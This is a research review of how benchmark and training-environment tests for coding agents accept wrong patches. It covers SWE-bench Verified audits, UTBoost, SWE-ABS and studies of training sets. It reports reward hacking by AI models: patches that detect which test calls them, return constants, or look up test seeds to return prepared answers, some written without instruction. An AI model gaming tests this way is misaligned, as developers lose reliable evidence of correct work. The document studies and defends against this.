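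Both the original and the enlarged suites are still in everyday use. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a report on training a base model, uses HumanEval, MBPP and EvalPlus to measure programming ability, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses HumanEval+ to compare ways of wording a request. *PaT* (2026), a paper on directing computing time to harder problems, also uses EvalPlus. It warns that a method that selects or revises its programs can gain an unfair advantage on MBPP, because the prompt contains the tests.

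MBPP has been used for training from the start. Austin and colleagues set aside 374 of its tasks to fine-tune their models, but they trained on the written solutions, so weak tests could not reward a wrong program. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks uses the tests as the reward. Zhang ran this kind of training with the original tests and with the extra tests to compare the effects. Zhang also cites another 2026 project that rewards its model according to the fraction of MBPP tests it passes, but does not examine how good the tests are.

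The gaps in MBPP's tests are spread unevenly across the tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Of the programs that passed MBPP's tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. On about two thirds of the tasks that Zhang later compared with the training results, every program that passed MBPP's tests also passed the extra ones. A model that trains on MBPP will therefore receive most of its undeserved rewards on a minority of the tasks.

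## What is wrong with the tests behind SWE-bench Verified?

Patches for SWE-bench Verified are harder to check than HumanEval solutions, most of which a reader can check in a minute or two. A patch may change only a few lines, but judging it requires knowing how the rest of a large project relies on those lines. OpenAI has examined the benchmark mainly for tests that are too strict. Most of the evidence on weak tests comes from outside researchers, whose estimates differ widely.

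### How 1,699 tasks became 500

In 2024 OpenAI suspected that SWE-bench was underrating models, because some tasks looked impossible however well a model could program. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* cites the task scikit-learn-14520. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` argument and wondered whether there was a reason. The test passes only if the function issues a warning in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the pull request, a discussion the model never sees.

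To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks, chosen at random. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on two faults: an issue too vague to work from, and fail-to-pass tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 for either fault. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% in all, which left about 540. To get to 500, it kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer over an hour and picked the rest at random.

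A developer could also note in a free-text field that the tests were easy to game, and OpenAI dropped tasks with serious problems of any kind, but nobody had to look for that one. A task that OpenAI presents as a good example shows what such a review can overlook. In SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The developers who fixed it added one line to the tests:

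```python
assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
```

A reviewer gave these tests the best possible rating because the line checks exactly the case in the issue, so any correct fix will pass. But a patch could also pass if it handled this expression correctly but got a similar one wrong, unless an older test caught the error.

The review did remove many impossible tasks. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The score also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase did not come only from a larger share of easy tasks.

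### Tests that reject correct patches

Many over-strict tests remained after the review. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or issue text of 59.4% of these tasks.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that OpenAI calls too narrow, meaning they accept only one way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for pylint-4551 import a function by a name that does not appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning they check behaviour the issue does not describe. A further 5.1% had other problems.

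The tests for the task sympy-18199 check more than its issue describes. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The issue describes only this omission, but the pull request that fixed it also resolved two other issues with the same function, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the fix described in the issue and then failed the tests for the other two. This can happen because SWE-bench's method of building tasks can pair the text of one issue with all the tests from a pull request that resolved several.

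The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, so if the engineers judged correctly, at least 16.4% of the tasks in the whole benchmark are flawed. The share is probably not much higher, because o3 regularly passed the other 362 tasks, which would be difficult if their tests rejected most correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 33 studies, cautions that estimating the rate for the full benchmark would require a representative sample.

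The audit also does not measure how many wrong patches pass. Its sample is poorly suited to finding them, because weak tests make a task easier to pass and OpenAI left out the tasks that o3 passed consistently.

Models can pass some of the 82 faulty tasks. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, but *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 85.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so that model must have passed at least seven. A model can pass an over-strict test by guessing the required details or by remembering them from training, as GPT-5.2 apparently did on some of the 31 nearly impossible tasks that OpenAI saw it solve.

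Ma and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 formal specifications of the required behaviour, which AI agents had written with access to the gold patch and the hidden tests. Its score rose to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the formal language. Part of the gain came from knowing which functions to change, since that information alone raised the score to 88.2%. Some of the rest probably came from the specifications stating requirements that the tests check but the issues leave unclear.

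### Running the tests that the benchmark skips

Soon after SWE-bench was released, there was evidence that its tests also accepted wrong patches. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues manually checked 251 patches that an agent using GPT-4 had written for the original benchmark, and judged that 12.75% were wrong but had passed the tests.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined the 877 patches that three agents had used to pass tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They first point out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers edited in the pull request, and that even the pass-to-pass tests come from those files. A patch can therefore break something that only other files test without affecting its score.

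Wang and colleagues ran all the test files they could find in each project. They ignored failures that concerned only coding style, such as spaces at the end of a line, and ran the relevant tests 20 times with the gold patch to exclude unreliable ones. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the gold patch passes. One was for django-13279, where Django had to save session data in an older format under a certain setting. The agent's patch apparently wrote data that Django's existing function for reading the old format could not decode. A test for that function was in a file that the pull request had not changed.

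These 68 errors are hard to dispute because the projects' own developers wrote the tests that expose them. The benchmark's scoring rule left those tests out. Any coding environment that copies the rule can have the same gap, though running the full set of tests would close it.

### Looking for a difference from the gold patch

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find errors that no existing test catches. The program searches for differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the gold patch. It runs the project's tests and records which functions they call on the way to the code that the patches change. It then selects up to ten of the functions that the tests call directly, choosing those closest to the change. For each function, it gives GPT-4o mini both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. The model gets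 ten tries per function and two rounds to repair tests that don't work. PatchDiff keeps a test only if it passes 20 times out of 20 with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. The developers' own tests had exposed only 45 of these.

A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand, using the issue, the code and the test results. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Of the wrong patches, 11 fixed the issue but broke something else, six fixed only part of the issue, three made unnecessary changes that caused problems, and two contained coding mistakes, such as using an undefined name.

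The agent's patch for sympy-22714 is one of those that broke something else. SymPy has a mode that postpones calculations. With this mode on, creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 failed with an error about imaginary coordinates, because the check for imaginary numbers treated every number as imaginary. The gold patch corrects the check. The agent's patch skips it whenever the mode is on, which removes the false error but also allows points whose coordinates really are imaginary. PatchDiff's test creates such a point and checks that this raises an error.

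One undecided case is matplotlib-25311, a task about a plotting library. Saving a figure caused a crash because the figure held a reference to its canvas, the object that draws it on screen. The agent's patch leaves out the canvas when saving, so the figure has none when it is loaded again. With the gold patch, the canvas is available after loading. The issue describes only the crash, and Wang and colleagues found nothing in the project to settle whether a loaded figure should have a canvas.

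If the 77 patches are typical, about 74 of the 260 are wrong. Another 23 patches that PatchDiff had not flagged failed a developers' test, bringing the total to 97, or 11% of all passing patches. Excluding these patches would lower the agents' scores by about six percentage points. Because the sample was small, the true share could be roughly 9% to 14%. The undecided cases create more uncertainty than the sample size does, since the share would be 31% if all of them were wrong.

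### New tests from a language model

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to add the missing tests to the benchmark. Their generator gave GPT-4o the issue, the developers' tests and an outline of the project. The model picked the files, then the functions, then the lines where new tests belonged, and wrote the tests. It produced 61 versions of them for each task, most at settings that make its output more varied. The researchers then ran the new tests on the gold patch and on agents' patches that had passed the old tests. Whenever the gold patch and an agent's patch gave different results, two of the researchers read the tests and the patches to decide whether the old tests had been inadequate.

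They reached that conclusion for 26 of the 500 tasks. One was seaborn-3010, which requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing values. The original test uses data with values missing from both x and y. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that drops the missing values from x and y separately and reports an error if x and y then have different numbers of values. The patch passes the original test but fails when only x has missing values.

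Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these 26 tasks, and 92 of those patches (15.7%) failed the new tests. The percentage excludes passing patches on the other 474 tasks, so it is not the error rate for the whole benchmark.

UTBoost also found a fault in how the benchmark reads test results, separate from the quality of the tests. The benchmark's software identifies passing tests by searching the text log of the test run, and it often misread entries that ran over two lines. In django-13710, for example, it recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. The researchers corrected the test lists of 271 tasks and found 79 patches that the benchmark had wrongly counted as passing. After both kinds of correction, 11 of the 45 agents changed rank, and the top two, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%.

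### Slicing and mutation

Yu later led SWE-ABS, which searched much harder. Yu and colleagues showed GPT-5 the gold patch for each task and had it write new tests. The model then reviewed its tests and loosened any requirements that only the gold patch would meet, such as the exact wording of an error message. For astropy-13033, a task from an astronomy library, it replaced a check for the full error message with a check that the message mentions the right column names and a few key words.

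The next step is program slicing, which identifies the code that a patch affects. Starting from the lines that the gold patch changes, SWE-ABS follows the variables to lines that use a value the patch sets and lines that set a value the patch uses. It stays within the same function or class to keep the result manageable. If the tests never run some of these lines, GPT-5 adds tests that do. This deals with coverage gaps but can miss effects in other parts of the project.

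SWE-ABS looks for semantic blind spots with a form of mutation testing, which means planting errors in a program to see whether its tests fail. GPT-5 writes up to two versions of each gold patch that are meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the developers' tests. Three language models then vote on whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the gold patch. On a sample of 100, the votes on behaviour matched human judgement 98% of the time. GPT-5 then writes another test to catch any wrong version that also passes the new tests, and relaxes any test that a harmless version fails.

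One altered patch was for astropy-14365, which concerns a file format where the word "NO", in any capitalization, is supposed to mark a missing value. The gold patch accepts "NO", "no", "No" and "nO", but the altered version accepts only "NO" and "no". The developers' tests cover only those two, so the altered version passes.

Yu and colleagues ran the finished tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. They rejected at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%), which Yu and colleagues count as strengthened. The results include corrections to 53 tasks where the researchers found the new tests too strict. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

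Some of the rejected patches are plainly wrong. The sphinx-8265 issue concerns a documentation tool that converts analysed Python code back into text. One agent's patch turns the expression `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is not valid Python. The original tests did not include an empty pair of parentheses.

The rejected patches are concentrated on certain tasks. About half the tasks have none, and the rest have nearly nine each on average. Each task has about 22 passing patches on average, so if errors were scattered at random, almost every task would have at least one rejected patch. On many of the tasks whose tests have gaps, several agents wrote patches that passed because of those gaps, as one would expect if models tend to make the same mistakes on a given task. The agents are not fully independent, however, because some use the same underlying model.

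Yu and colleagues also measured what each step contributed. GPT-5's initial tests rejected at least one patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised the number to 198, and the altered patches raised it to 251. As with HumanEval, extending coverage exposed fewer problems than looking for semantic blind spots.

### Why the estimates run from 1% to 31%

The most recent estimate is also the highest. Ma and colleagues used a language model to look for tests that would fail with Claude Opus 4.8's patches and pass with the gold patches. The model's score dropped from 85.0% to 58.2%, which means that the search found a difference for 134 of its 425 passing patches, or 31.5%. (Ma and colleagues give the figure as 26.8% of the passing patches, but that is the drop as a share of all 500 tasks.)

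| Source and method | Passing patches checked | Share rejected or judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all developers' tests | 877, from three agents | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, estimate from manual inspection | the same 877 | about 11% |
| Wang and colleagues, any difference PatchDiff found | the same 877 | 29.6% |
| UTBoost, new tests | 584, on 26 tasks with weak tests | 15.7% |
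| SWE-ABS, rerun of UTBoost's tests | 11,041, from 30 agents | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS, new tests | the same 11,041 | 19.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, any difference found | 425, from one model | 31.5% |

Part of the spread comes from which patches the researchers checked. UTBoost's tests rejected 15.7% of the patches on tasks already known to have weak tests, but only about 1% (105 of 11,041) in the later study, which covered the whole benchmark. The later study also used newer agents, and UTBoost's tests rejected their patches on only ten tasks, probably because these agents avoided some of the older agents' mistakes.

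Better models still produce passes that fail under stronger tests. Yu and colleagues also applied the SWE-ABS tests to a set of models that all used the same simple agent program. GPT-4o had passed 23.2% of the tasks and lost 28% of those passes under the new tests. Claude 4.5 Opus had passed 74.4% and lost 22%. Its original score was about three times as high as GPT-4o's, but its share of doubtful passes was only modestly lower. The two sets of patches are not quite comparable, because Claude 4.5 Opus also solved some harder tasks.

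The effort put into the search matters more. On the same 11,041 patches, the SWE-ABS tests rejected about 20 times as many as UTBoost's. SWE-ABS used a stronger model, showed it the gold patch and used altered patches to find gaps. Wang and colleagues saw a similar contrast on 133 patches. PatchDiff found differences for 56, while two general-purpose test generators found none, largely because they could not produce working tests for most of the projects. A low figure may therefore mean only that the search was weak. Adding tests can never turn a failing patch into a passing one, so a longer search can only raise the number of rejections, whether or not the extra ones are justified.

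Ma and colleagues count a patch as wrong if it differs from the gold patch, but Wang and colleagues do not, and their data yield 11% or 31% depending on what one assumes about the undecided patches. SWE-ABS falls between the two approaches. It tries to remove tests that merely enforce the gold patch's details, but it has no category for patches that might be acceptable. When Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches, they put 47 under faulty logic, 35 under incomplete fixes and the rest under smaller categories such as wrong types, which included even the debatable patches for django-10973.

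Human judgement does not fully settle such cases either. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which five professional developers assessed each of 189 automatically generated patches. All five agreed on only 118 of them.

The most defensible estimate is that about one in ten patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified is wrong by a standard few developers would dispute. That estimate is based on patches from late 2024 agents, and no one has repeated the manual inspection on a comparable sample from newer ones. About another two in ten behave differently from the gold patch in ways the issue does not settle. In training, rewarding a patch that breaks existing behaviour reinforces a mistake, whereas rewarding one that makes a reasonable choice the issue left open does no obvious harm.

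## Do the environments used for training accept wrong code too?

Researchers have audited benchmarks far more than training environments. Most of the direct evidence about training environments dates from 2026 and covers public collections. The tests in these collections also accept wrong code, at measured rates from about 2% to 30%, depending on who wrote the patches and what the auditor counted.

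### Where the training tests come from

SWE-bench builds tasks only from merged pull requests that resolve an issue and edit the tests, which limits how many tasks it can produce. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) instead got a repository running with most of its tests passing, then put bugs into it. A language model wrote some of the bugs by rewriting functions. Others came from random edits by a program, such as removing a loop, or from undoing an old pull request. The researchers kept a bug if it broke at least one test that had passed before. The broken tests became the fail-to-pass tests, and the gold patch undoes the bug. A model then wrote the issue text from the bug, one of the broken tests and the test output. This gave 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories. The tests in each task therefore detect the inserted bug, but they may still miss a bad repair of it.

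*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) built its tasks from commits, the individual changes recorded in a project's history, so it needed neither pull requests nor issues. It used a commit's own tests when they were suitable and generated tests otherwise. A model wrote the issue text here too. R2E-Gym has more than 8,100 tasks, of which 4,578 come from repositories that SWE-bench does not use.

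*Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) contains 207,489 trajectories, which are step-by-step records of agents' attempts at coding tasks. In 65,244 of them, the final patch passed its tests. The tasks come from a larger set, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), which was built from merged pull requests and the tests in them, much as SWE-bench was. Unlike SWE-bench, *SWE-rebench V2* validates each task with the project's full test suite, not just the edited test files.

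Developers often use such tests to select training examples rather than to compute a reward. For instance, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt SWE-smith tasks, kept 5,016 trajectories that passed, and trained a smaller model to imitate them. With this method, a wrong patch that passes the tests becomes a training example.

All these collections use SWE-bench's check that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Some add a quality filter, but *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026), a study of how to train coding agents, points out that the filters behind SWE-rebench look for tests that demand too much, not for tests that would accept a wrong patch. The human review of SWE-bench Verified had the same bias.

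### Searching for wrong patches that pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how easily a model can pass tests with a wrong patch when it tries to. Rajan first used a sample of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue text, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and told it to write up to three patches that would pass without fixing the problem. Of the 127 patches that Rajan ran, 25 passed, on 14 different tasks.

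In the paper's first version, from June 2026, Rajan counted all 14 tasks as hackable, a rate of 28.6%. In later versions, Rajan compares each passing patch with the gold patch in two steps. The first step compares the text of the changed lines, ignoring spacing and comments. For the second, Claude Opus 5.5 writes a script that calls the changed code on six to twelve inputs, and Rajan runs the script with both patches. A task counts as hackable only if some passing patch gives a different result from the gold patch.

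Three of the 14 tasks failed this check because the only patches that passed were essentially the gold patch. The supposed attack on django-11179 copies it line for line, and the two on django-11451 differ only in writing `return None` where the gold patch has `return`. Without these three tasks, the rate is 11 of 49, or 22.4%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 36%. The sample also covers only two of the benchmark's 12 repositories, because Rajan took the first tasks in the dataset's order.

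Some of the remaining patches are blatant hacks. The patch for astropy-13236 checks which function called it and makes the requested change only if the caller is one of two particular tests. In django-11133, a web response has to handle a `memoryview`, a Python object that gives access to raw bytes, but the model's patch ignores the bytes and always returns the word "memoryview". Other patches are debatable. The issue for django-11163 concerns an empty list of fields, and the patch handles an empty list, whereas the gold patch also handles other empty collections. The rate falls to 16.3% if one counts only the patches that looked like hacks when read, and to 8.2% if the difference must appear on an input that the issue states.

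Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger attacker, found more hackable tasks with the same prompt, averaging 57.8% over three runs. On 21.8% of the tasks, its patch behaved differently from the gold patch on an input stated in the issue. When Rajan withheld the excerpt of the gold patch, the two rates fell to 32.0% and 10.2%. Nearly a third of the patches that passed in those runs were the gold patch, compared with 4% when the model could see what to avoid. Sometimes fixing the bug is the shortest way to pass the tests, though the model may also have remembered fixes from such a well-known benchmark. The lower rates are closer to what would happen in training, where a model does not see the gold patch, but the attacker in those runs could still read the fail-to-pass tests.

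Rajan also checked whether hackable tasks are easier to pass for models that are not trying to cheat. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, the pass rate on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks with the same difficulty rating. Most of this gap comes from tasks with over-strict tests, which block right and wrong patches alike and so make a task neither hackable nor easy to pass. When Rajan instead grouped the 32 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had passed at all, honestly or not, the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points. With all three runs pooled, models still passed hackable tasks more often than other passable ones, by more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.014). Rajan calls this effect real but modest, and it rests on a comparison of 29 tasks with ten.

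Rajan's own attack on training environments covered only 16 usable tasks from R2E-Gym, of which between two and four were hackable. The exact number is uncertain because the experiment saved only excerpts of the attacking files, so Rajan could not run the comparison needed to settle the number.

Liu and colleagues, in the *Arctic-SWE* project, did a much larger search, covering 17,861 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. They used an agent based on the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The agent could see the gold patch and the tests, and had to write wrong patches that a competent programmer might plausibly produce from the issue alone, such as a fix for only the reported case. It then ran each patch through the same scoring program that training uses. On 30.0% of the tasks, a wrong patch earned the full reward. The rate was 21.8% for SWE-rebench V2, 28.1% for R2E-Gym and 35.5% for Scale-SWE.

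In one R2E-Gym task, from the Python image library Pillow, a function that should swap black and white crashed on two-colour images. The only fail-to-pass test calls the function on such an image without checking the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged gets the full reward. In a SWE-rebench V2 task, the agent was supposed to rename the class `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`. It instead added one line that makes the new name refer to the old class, and all 20 tests passed.

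Liu and colleagues chose these examples because they are short. No person checked the 30% figure. The rewards came from running the patches, but the agent decided which patches were wrong, and its report is the only record of what it ran. When the same model later tried to strengthen the 5,351 suites it had labeled too loose, it relabeled 281 of them as not weak, which gives some idea of the error. The search can also miss weak suites.

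### What ordinary attempts were rewarded for

A hackable task harms training only when a model submits a wrong patch that passes. Rajan therefore also examined patches that agents had written when simply trying to solve the tasks, and that developers had already used as training data.

In the largest check, Rajan extracted the submitted patches from 3,973 of the 5,016 SWE-smith trajectories and set aside the 280 that matched the gold fix. From the rest, Rajan picked 12 repositories, took one trajectory per task and compared each patch with the gold fix on inputs that a model chose. Of the 873 patches with a clear result, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the gold fix on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue describes.

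A difference may be harmless, for example if two programs return the same items in a different order. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 patches against the issue text and judged 60 wrong (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did not see the first verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged 32 others wrong. The rate is 6.4% counting only the patches both reviewers judged wrong, and 10.5% counting those that either did. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold fix, which can happen when a model writes the issue text after the fact.

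One of the wrong patches, for a server that issues login tokens, dropped the check that the connection is encrypted. Another loaded only 400 of a library's 589 lexers, the components that split source code into its basic parts. A few look like deliberate cheating, including one that detects the random seeds used in the tests and returns answers from a table the agent had prepared.

A second pass covered the remaining trajectories, with a cheaper model choosing the inputs and a stricter review. It brought the total to 324 wrong fixes, or 6.5% of all 5,016 trajectories, which makes it less likely that the first 12 repositories were unusual.

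Rajan repeated the procedure on two more training sets.

| Training set | Passing patches compared | Different on some input | Different on an input from the issue | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 60.7% | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | about 76% | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | not reported | not reported | 2.3% |

The R2E-Gym patches come from five repositories. They differ from the gold patch more often than the SWE-smith patches do, mainly on inputs the issue does not mention, because the gold patch in R2E-Gym is a real commit, which often adds things the issue did not ask for. One of the 26 patches judged wrong sets a website's cookie for every subdomain, even when the user has turned on the option meant to prevent that.

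The Open-SWE-Traces sample is more representative, with Python tasks from 229 repositories, but its nine wrong patches are a minimum. A patch counted as wrong only if two models and then a stricter review all rejected it. If every patch that only one of the two models rejected was wrong too, the rate would be 4.4%. Because the rules for calling a patch wrong differed between samples, the table does not show that the tests behind Open-SWE-Traces are better than the others. Seven of the nine patches were incomplete or broke something. The other two passed because the tests checked only unrelated changes from the same pull request, so a patch that did not address the issue could still earn the reward.

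No person labelled any of these training patches. The models that chose the inputs and reviewed the differences are all Claude models, so they could share blind spots that their agreement would not reveal.

A separate audit by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found a much higher figure in SWE-Gym, a training set of 2,438 Python tasks built with SWE-bench's method. A nine-billion-parameter model made eight attempts at each of 512 tasks, which produced 1,854 different passing patches. The auditors counted a patch as wrong if models from both Anthropic and OpenAI rated it incorrect and a script then confirmed a regression, meaning a result on which the old code and the gold patch agree but the new patch does not. By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were wrong. Another 37.3% were not confirmed wrong, but the two models did not both rate them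 correct. Two authors checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, without knowing the verdicts. One agreed that 10 were wrong and the other that 12 were. If those rates held for all the patches counted as wrong, the true share would be nearer 17% to 21%, though 15 patches is a very small sample.

Several differences could explain why this figure is so far above Rajan's 6.9%. Zhang and colleagues looked for regressions, meaning damage to behaviour that already worked, which the issue often does not mention. Rajan's reviewers examined only patches that differed on an input taken from the issue, so they never saw the 41% of SWE-smith patches that differed only on other inputs, some of which probably contain regressions. The model in the SWE-Gym audit was also weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Counting each distinct patch once also gives more weight to unusual patches, which are more likely to be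 wrong. However, the audit leaves out fixes that are merely incomplete. Neither figure covers every kind of error, so the full share of wrong code among rewarded patches is probably higher than Rajan's estimates for the models concerned.

The SWE-Gym audit found that over-strict tests were even more common. On 55% of the 2,001 tasks that the two models assessed, the tests rejected a fix that followed the issue.

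### What can pass and what does pass

The share of tasks that accept a wrong patch can be much higher than the share of passing patches that are wrong, even for the same tasks. In R2E-Gym, Liu and colleagues found a wrong patch that passes on 28% of the tasks, but only about 5% of the passing patches that Rajan compared were wrong. For SWE-rebench V2, which supplied the tasks for Open-SWE-Traces, the figures are 22% and 2%. Rajan saw the same pattern on DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark. Sonnet 5.5 hacked nine of its 112 tasks, with one or two attempts at each, while a review of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models confirmed only 12 as wrong.

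The difference arises partly because a search counts a task as weak if even one wrong patch passes the tests, however unlikely anyone is to write it. Most of the rest arises because capable models usually try to fix the bug and succeed. For example, the Pillow test would accept an unchanged image, but this doesn't affect the result when a model inverts the image correctly.

Estimating how much wrong code a training run rewards at the start requires the share of wrong patches among ordinary passing ones, preferably from the model that will be trained. At 5%, a run that rewards 100,000 attempts would reinforce about 5,000 wrong ones. The search rate would greatly overstate this, but it is a better estimate of how much wrong code a model could get accepted if it started looking for gaps. It also helps developers identify which test suites to repair. The ordinary rate can change during training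 as the model changes. The SWE-smith patch with the table of prepared answers shows that an agent may look for a gap without being told to.

### Terminal tasks

Other environments give the agent a command line and a task, such as configuring a server or recovering a damaged file, and a program checks the result. Rajan cites an audit by Zhong and colleagues in which AI agents tried to cheat on 1,968 such tasks and succeeded on 323, or 16%. A language model confirmed the successful cheats, and people checked 49 of the environments.

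Rajan's own attacks on terminal tasks rarely succeeded. Sonnet 5.5 hacked two of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a widely used benchmark of such tasks, and one of 67 in its scientific counterpart, Terminal-Bench-Science. But it got only one or two attempts per task in each setting. Rajan cites work by Zeng and colleagues in which Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 69.9% of its attacks on Terminal-Bench before the researchers strengthened the checks.

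Using a different method, Rajan found weaknesses that the attacks had missed. Rajan damaged the correct outputs for 40 of the scientific tasks in known ways and submitted them to the checking programs, five of which accepted an output that was clearly wrong. One program checked only the number of rows in each table and the smallest value, so it gave full marks even when Rajan replaced the locations of the optimum, a main part of the answer, with a "not a number" marker. These are benchmarks, and their checks are probably more careful than those in a large training set, so the rates may not apply there.

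### Inside the large laboratories

None of these audits covers the private environments in which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models. To audit them, an outsider would need the tests, the reference fixes and a working copy of the software for each task, which the companies keep private. Outsiders therefore know little about how many environments the companies have, where the tests come from or how often the tests accept wrong code.

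The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how Alibaba builds programming tasks for its Qwen models. The tasks come from GitHub pull requests and go through the same before-and-after check, which the team acknowledges does not ensure that the tests match the task. The team therefore screens tasks with a language model that judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests fit them. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the model's judgments scored 91% to 95% against human labels for clarity, but only 75% to 81% for whether the tests fit.

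Developers can also audit environments during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days across 147 environments, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 attempts. The auditors searched for attempts that had read the grading files and for large groups of attempts with exactly the same score, which usually means that a constant answer earns partial credit. For the three best attempts in each environment, they reconstructed the submitted work and checked what it did. These checks catch cheating well, but an honest-looking patch with a subtle error would probably go undetected unless it was among those three.

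The published figures could be too high or too low for the large laboratories. These companies can afford more review than an academic group, but if they build tasks from pull requests, as the Qwen Team does, they start with tests that developers wrote to check a single fix.

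## Why do different test writers leave out the same things?

Eckhardt and Lee showed that test writers who have never met will miss the same errors if some errors are easier to overlook than others. Their model does not explain what makes an error easy to overlook. Habit may be one reason, since people tend to check that things work rather than look for ways they could fail. Another may be that developers write tests for their own project, not to grade strangers' patches. Language models write the tests in some training sets, and most of the evidence so far suggests that they have similar habits.

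### The habit of confirming

People tend to test a belief with cases that should confirm it, which is called a positive test strategy. Programmers usually believe that the program works. To test a function that averages a list of numbers, most people would probably start with 2, 4 and 6 and check that the answer is 4. Fewer would think of an empty list, which causes a division by zero if the program doesn't handle it. Happy-path bias is the tendency to test the normal route through a program, called the happy path, more than unusual inputs and errors.

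Most early demonstrations of this tendency used abstract problems. In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) reported two experiments in which people with different levels of expertise checked whether software did what it was supposed to do. They found substantial evidence that these people favoured confirming tests. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) had testers think aloud, and concluded that the program's specification drives their ideas about what to test. If so, everyone's tests are likely to miss a case that the specification leaves out.

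It is unclear how much experience helps. *Exceptional Behaviors* (Hora and Fraser, 2026) reports that greater expertise partly reduced the bias in experiments by Teasley and colleagues. But *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017), a review of 65 articles, reports that programming expertise seems to make no difference, while knowledge of the subject and a complete specification do. The review also cites a finding that people trained in logical reasoning showed less bias.

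Developers do test bad inputs, at least when testing is all they have to do. Aniche, Treude and Zaidman (2021), in *How Developers Engineer Test Cases*, asked 13 professional developers to write tests for one of four text-handling functions from the Java library Commons Lang and to explain their thinking on video. Eleven of the 13 considered a boundary case or an error at least once, and together they did so 48 times. In a follow-up survey of 72 developers, 59% said they frequently or always aim to test all the exceptional cases they can see.

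In the videos, when the source of an idea for a test was clear, it was the code 32 times, the developer's mental picture of the program 22 times, and the documentation only ten times. Six developers judged how close they were to finishing by the share of the code that their tests ran. Only three went back through the documentation to look for statements they had not tested. If the code lacks a branch for a case it should handle, a developer who works through it branch by branch has nothing to prompt a test for that case.

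Some omissions were deliberate. One developer read in the documentation that the method treats the empty string like a missing value, and skipped that case without checking whether this was true. Another chose not to test the largest possible whole numbers, preferring to wait and see whether they caused trouble in real use.

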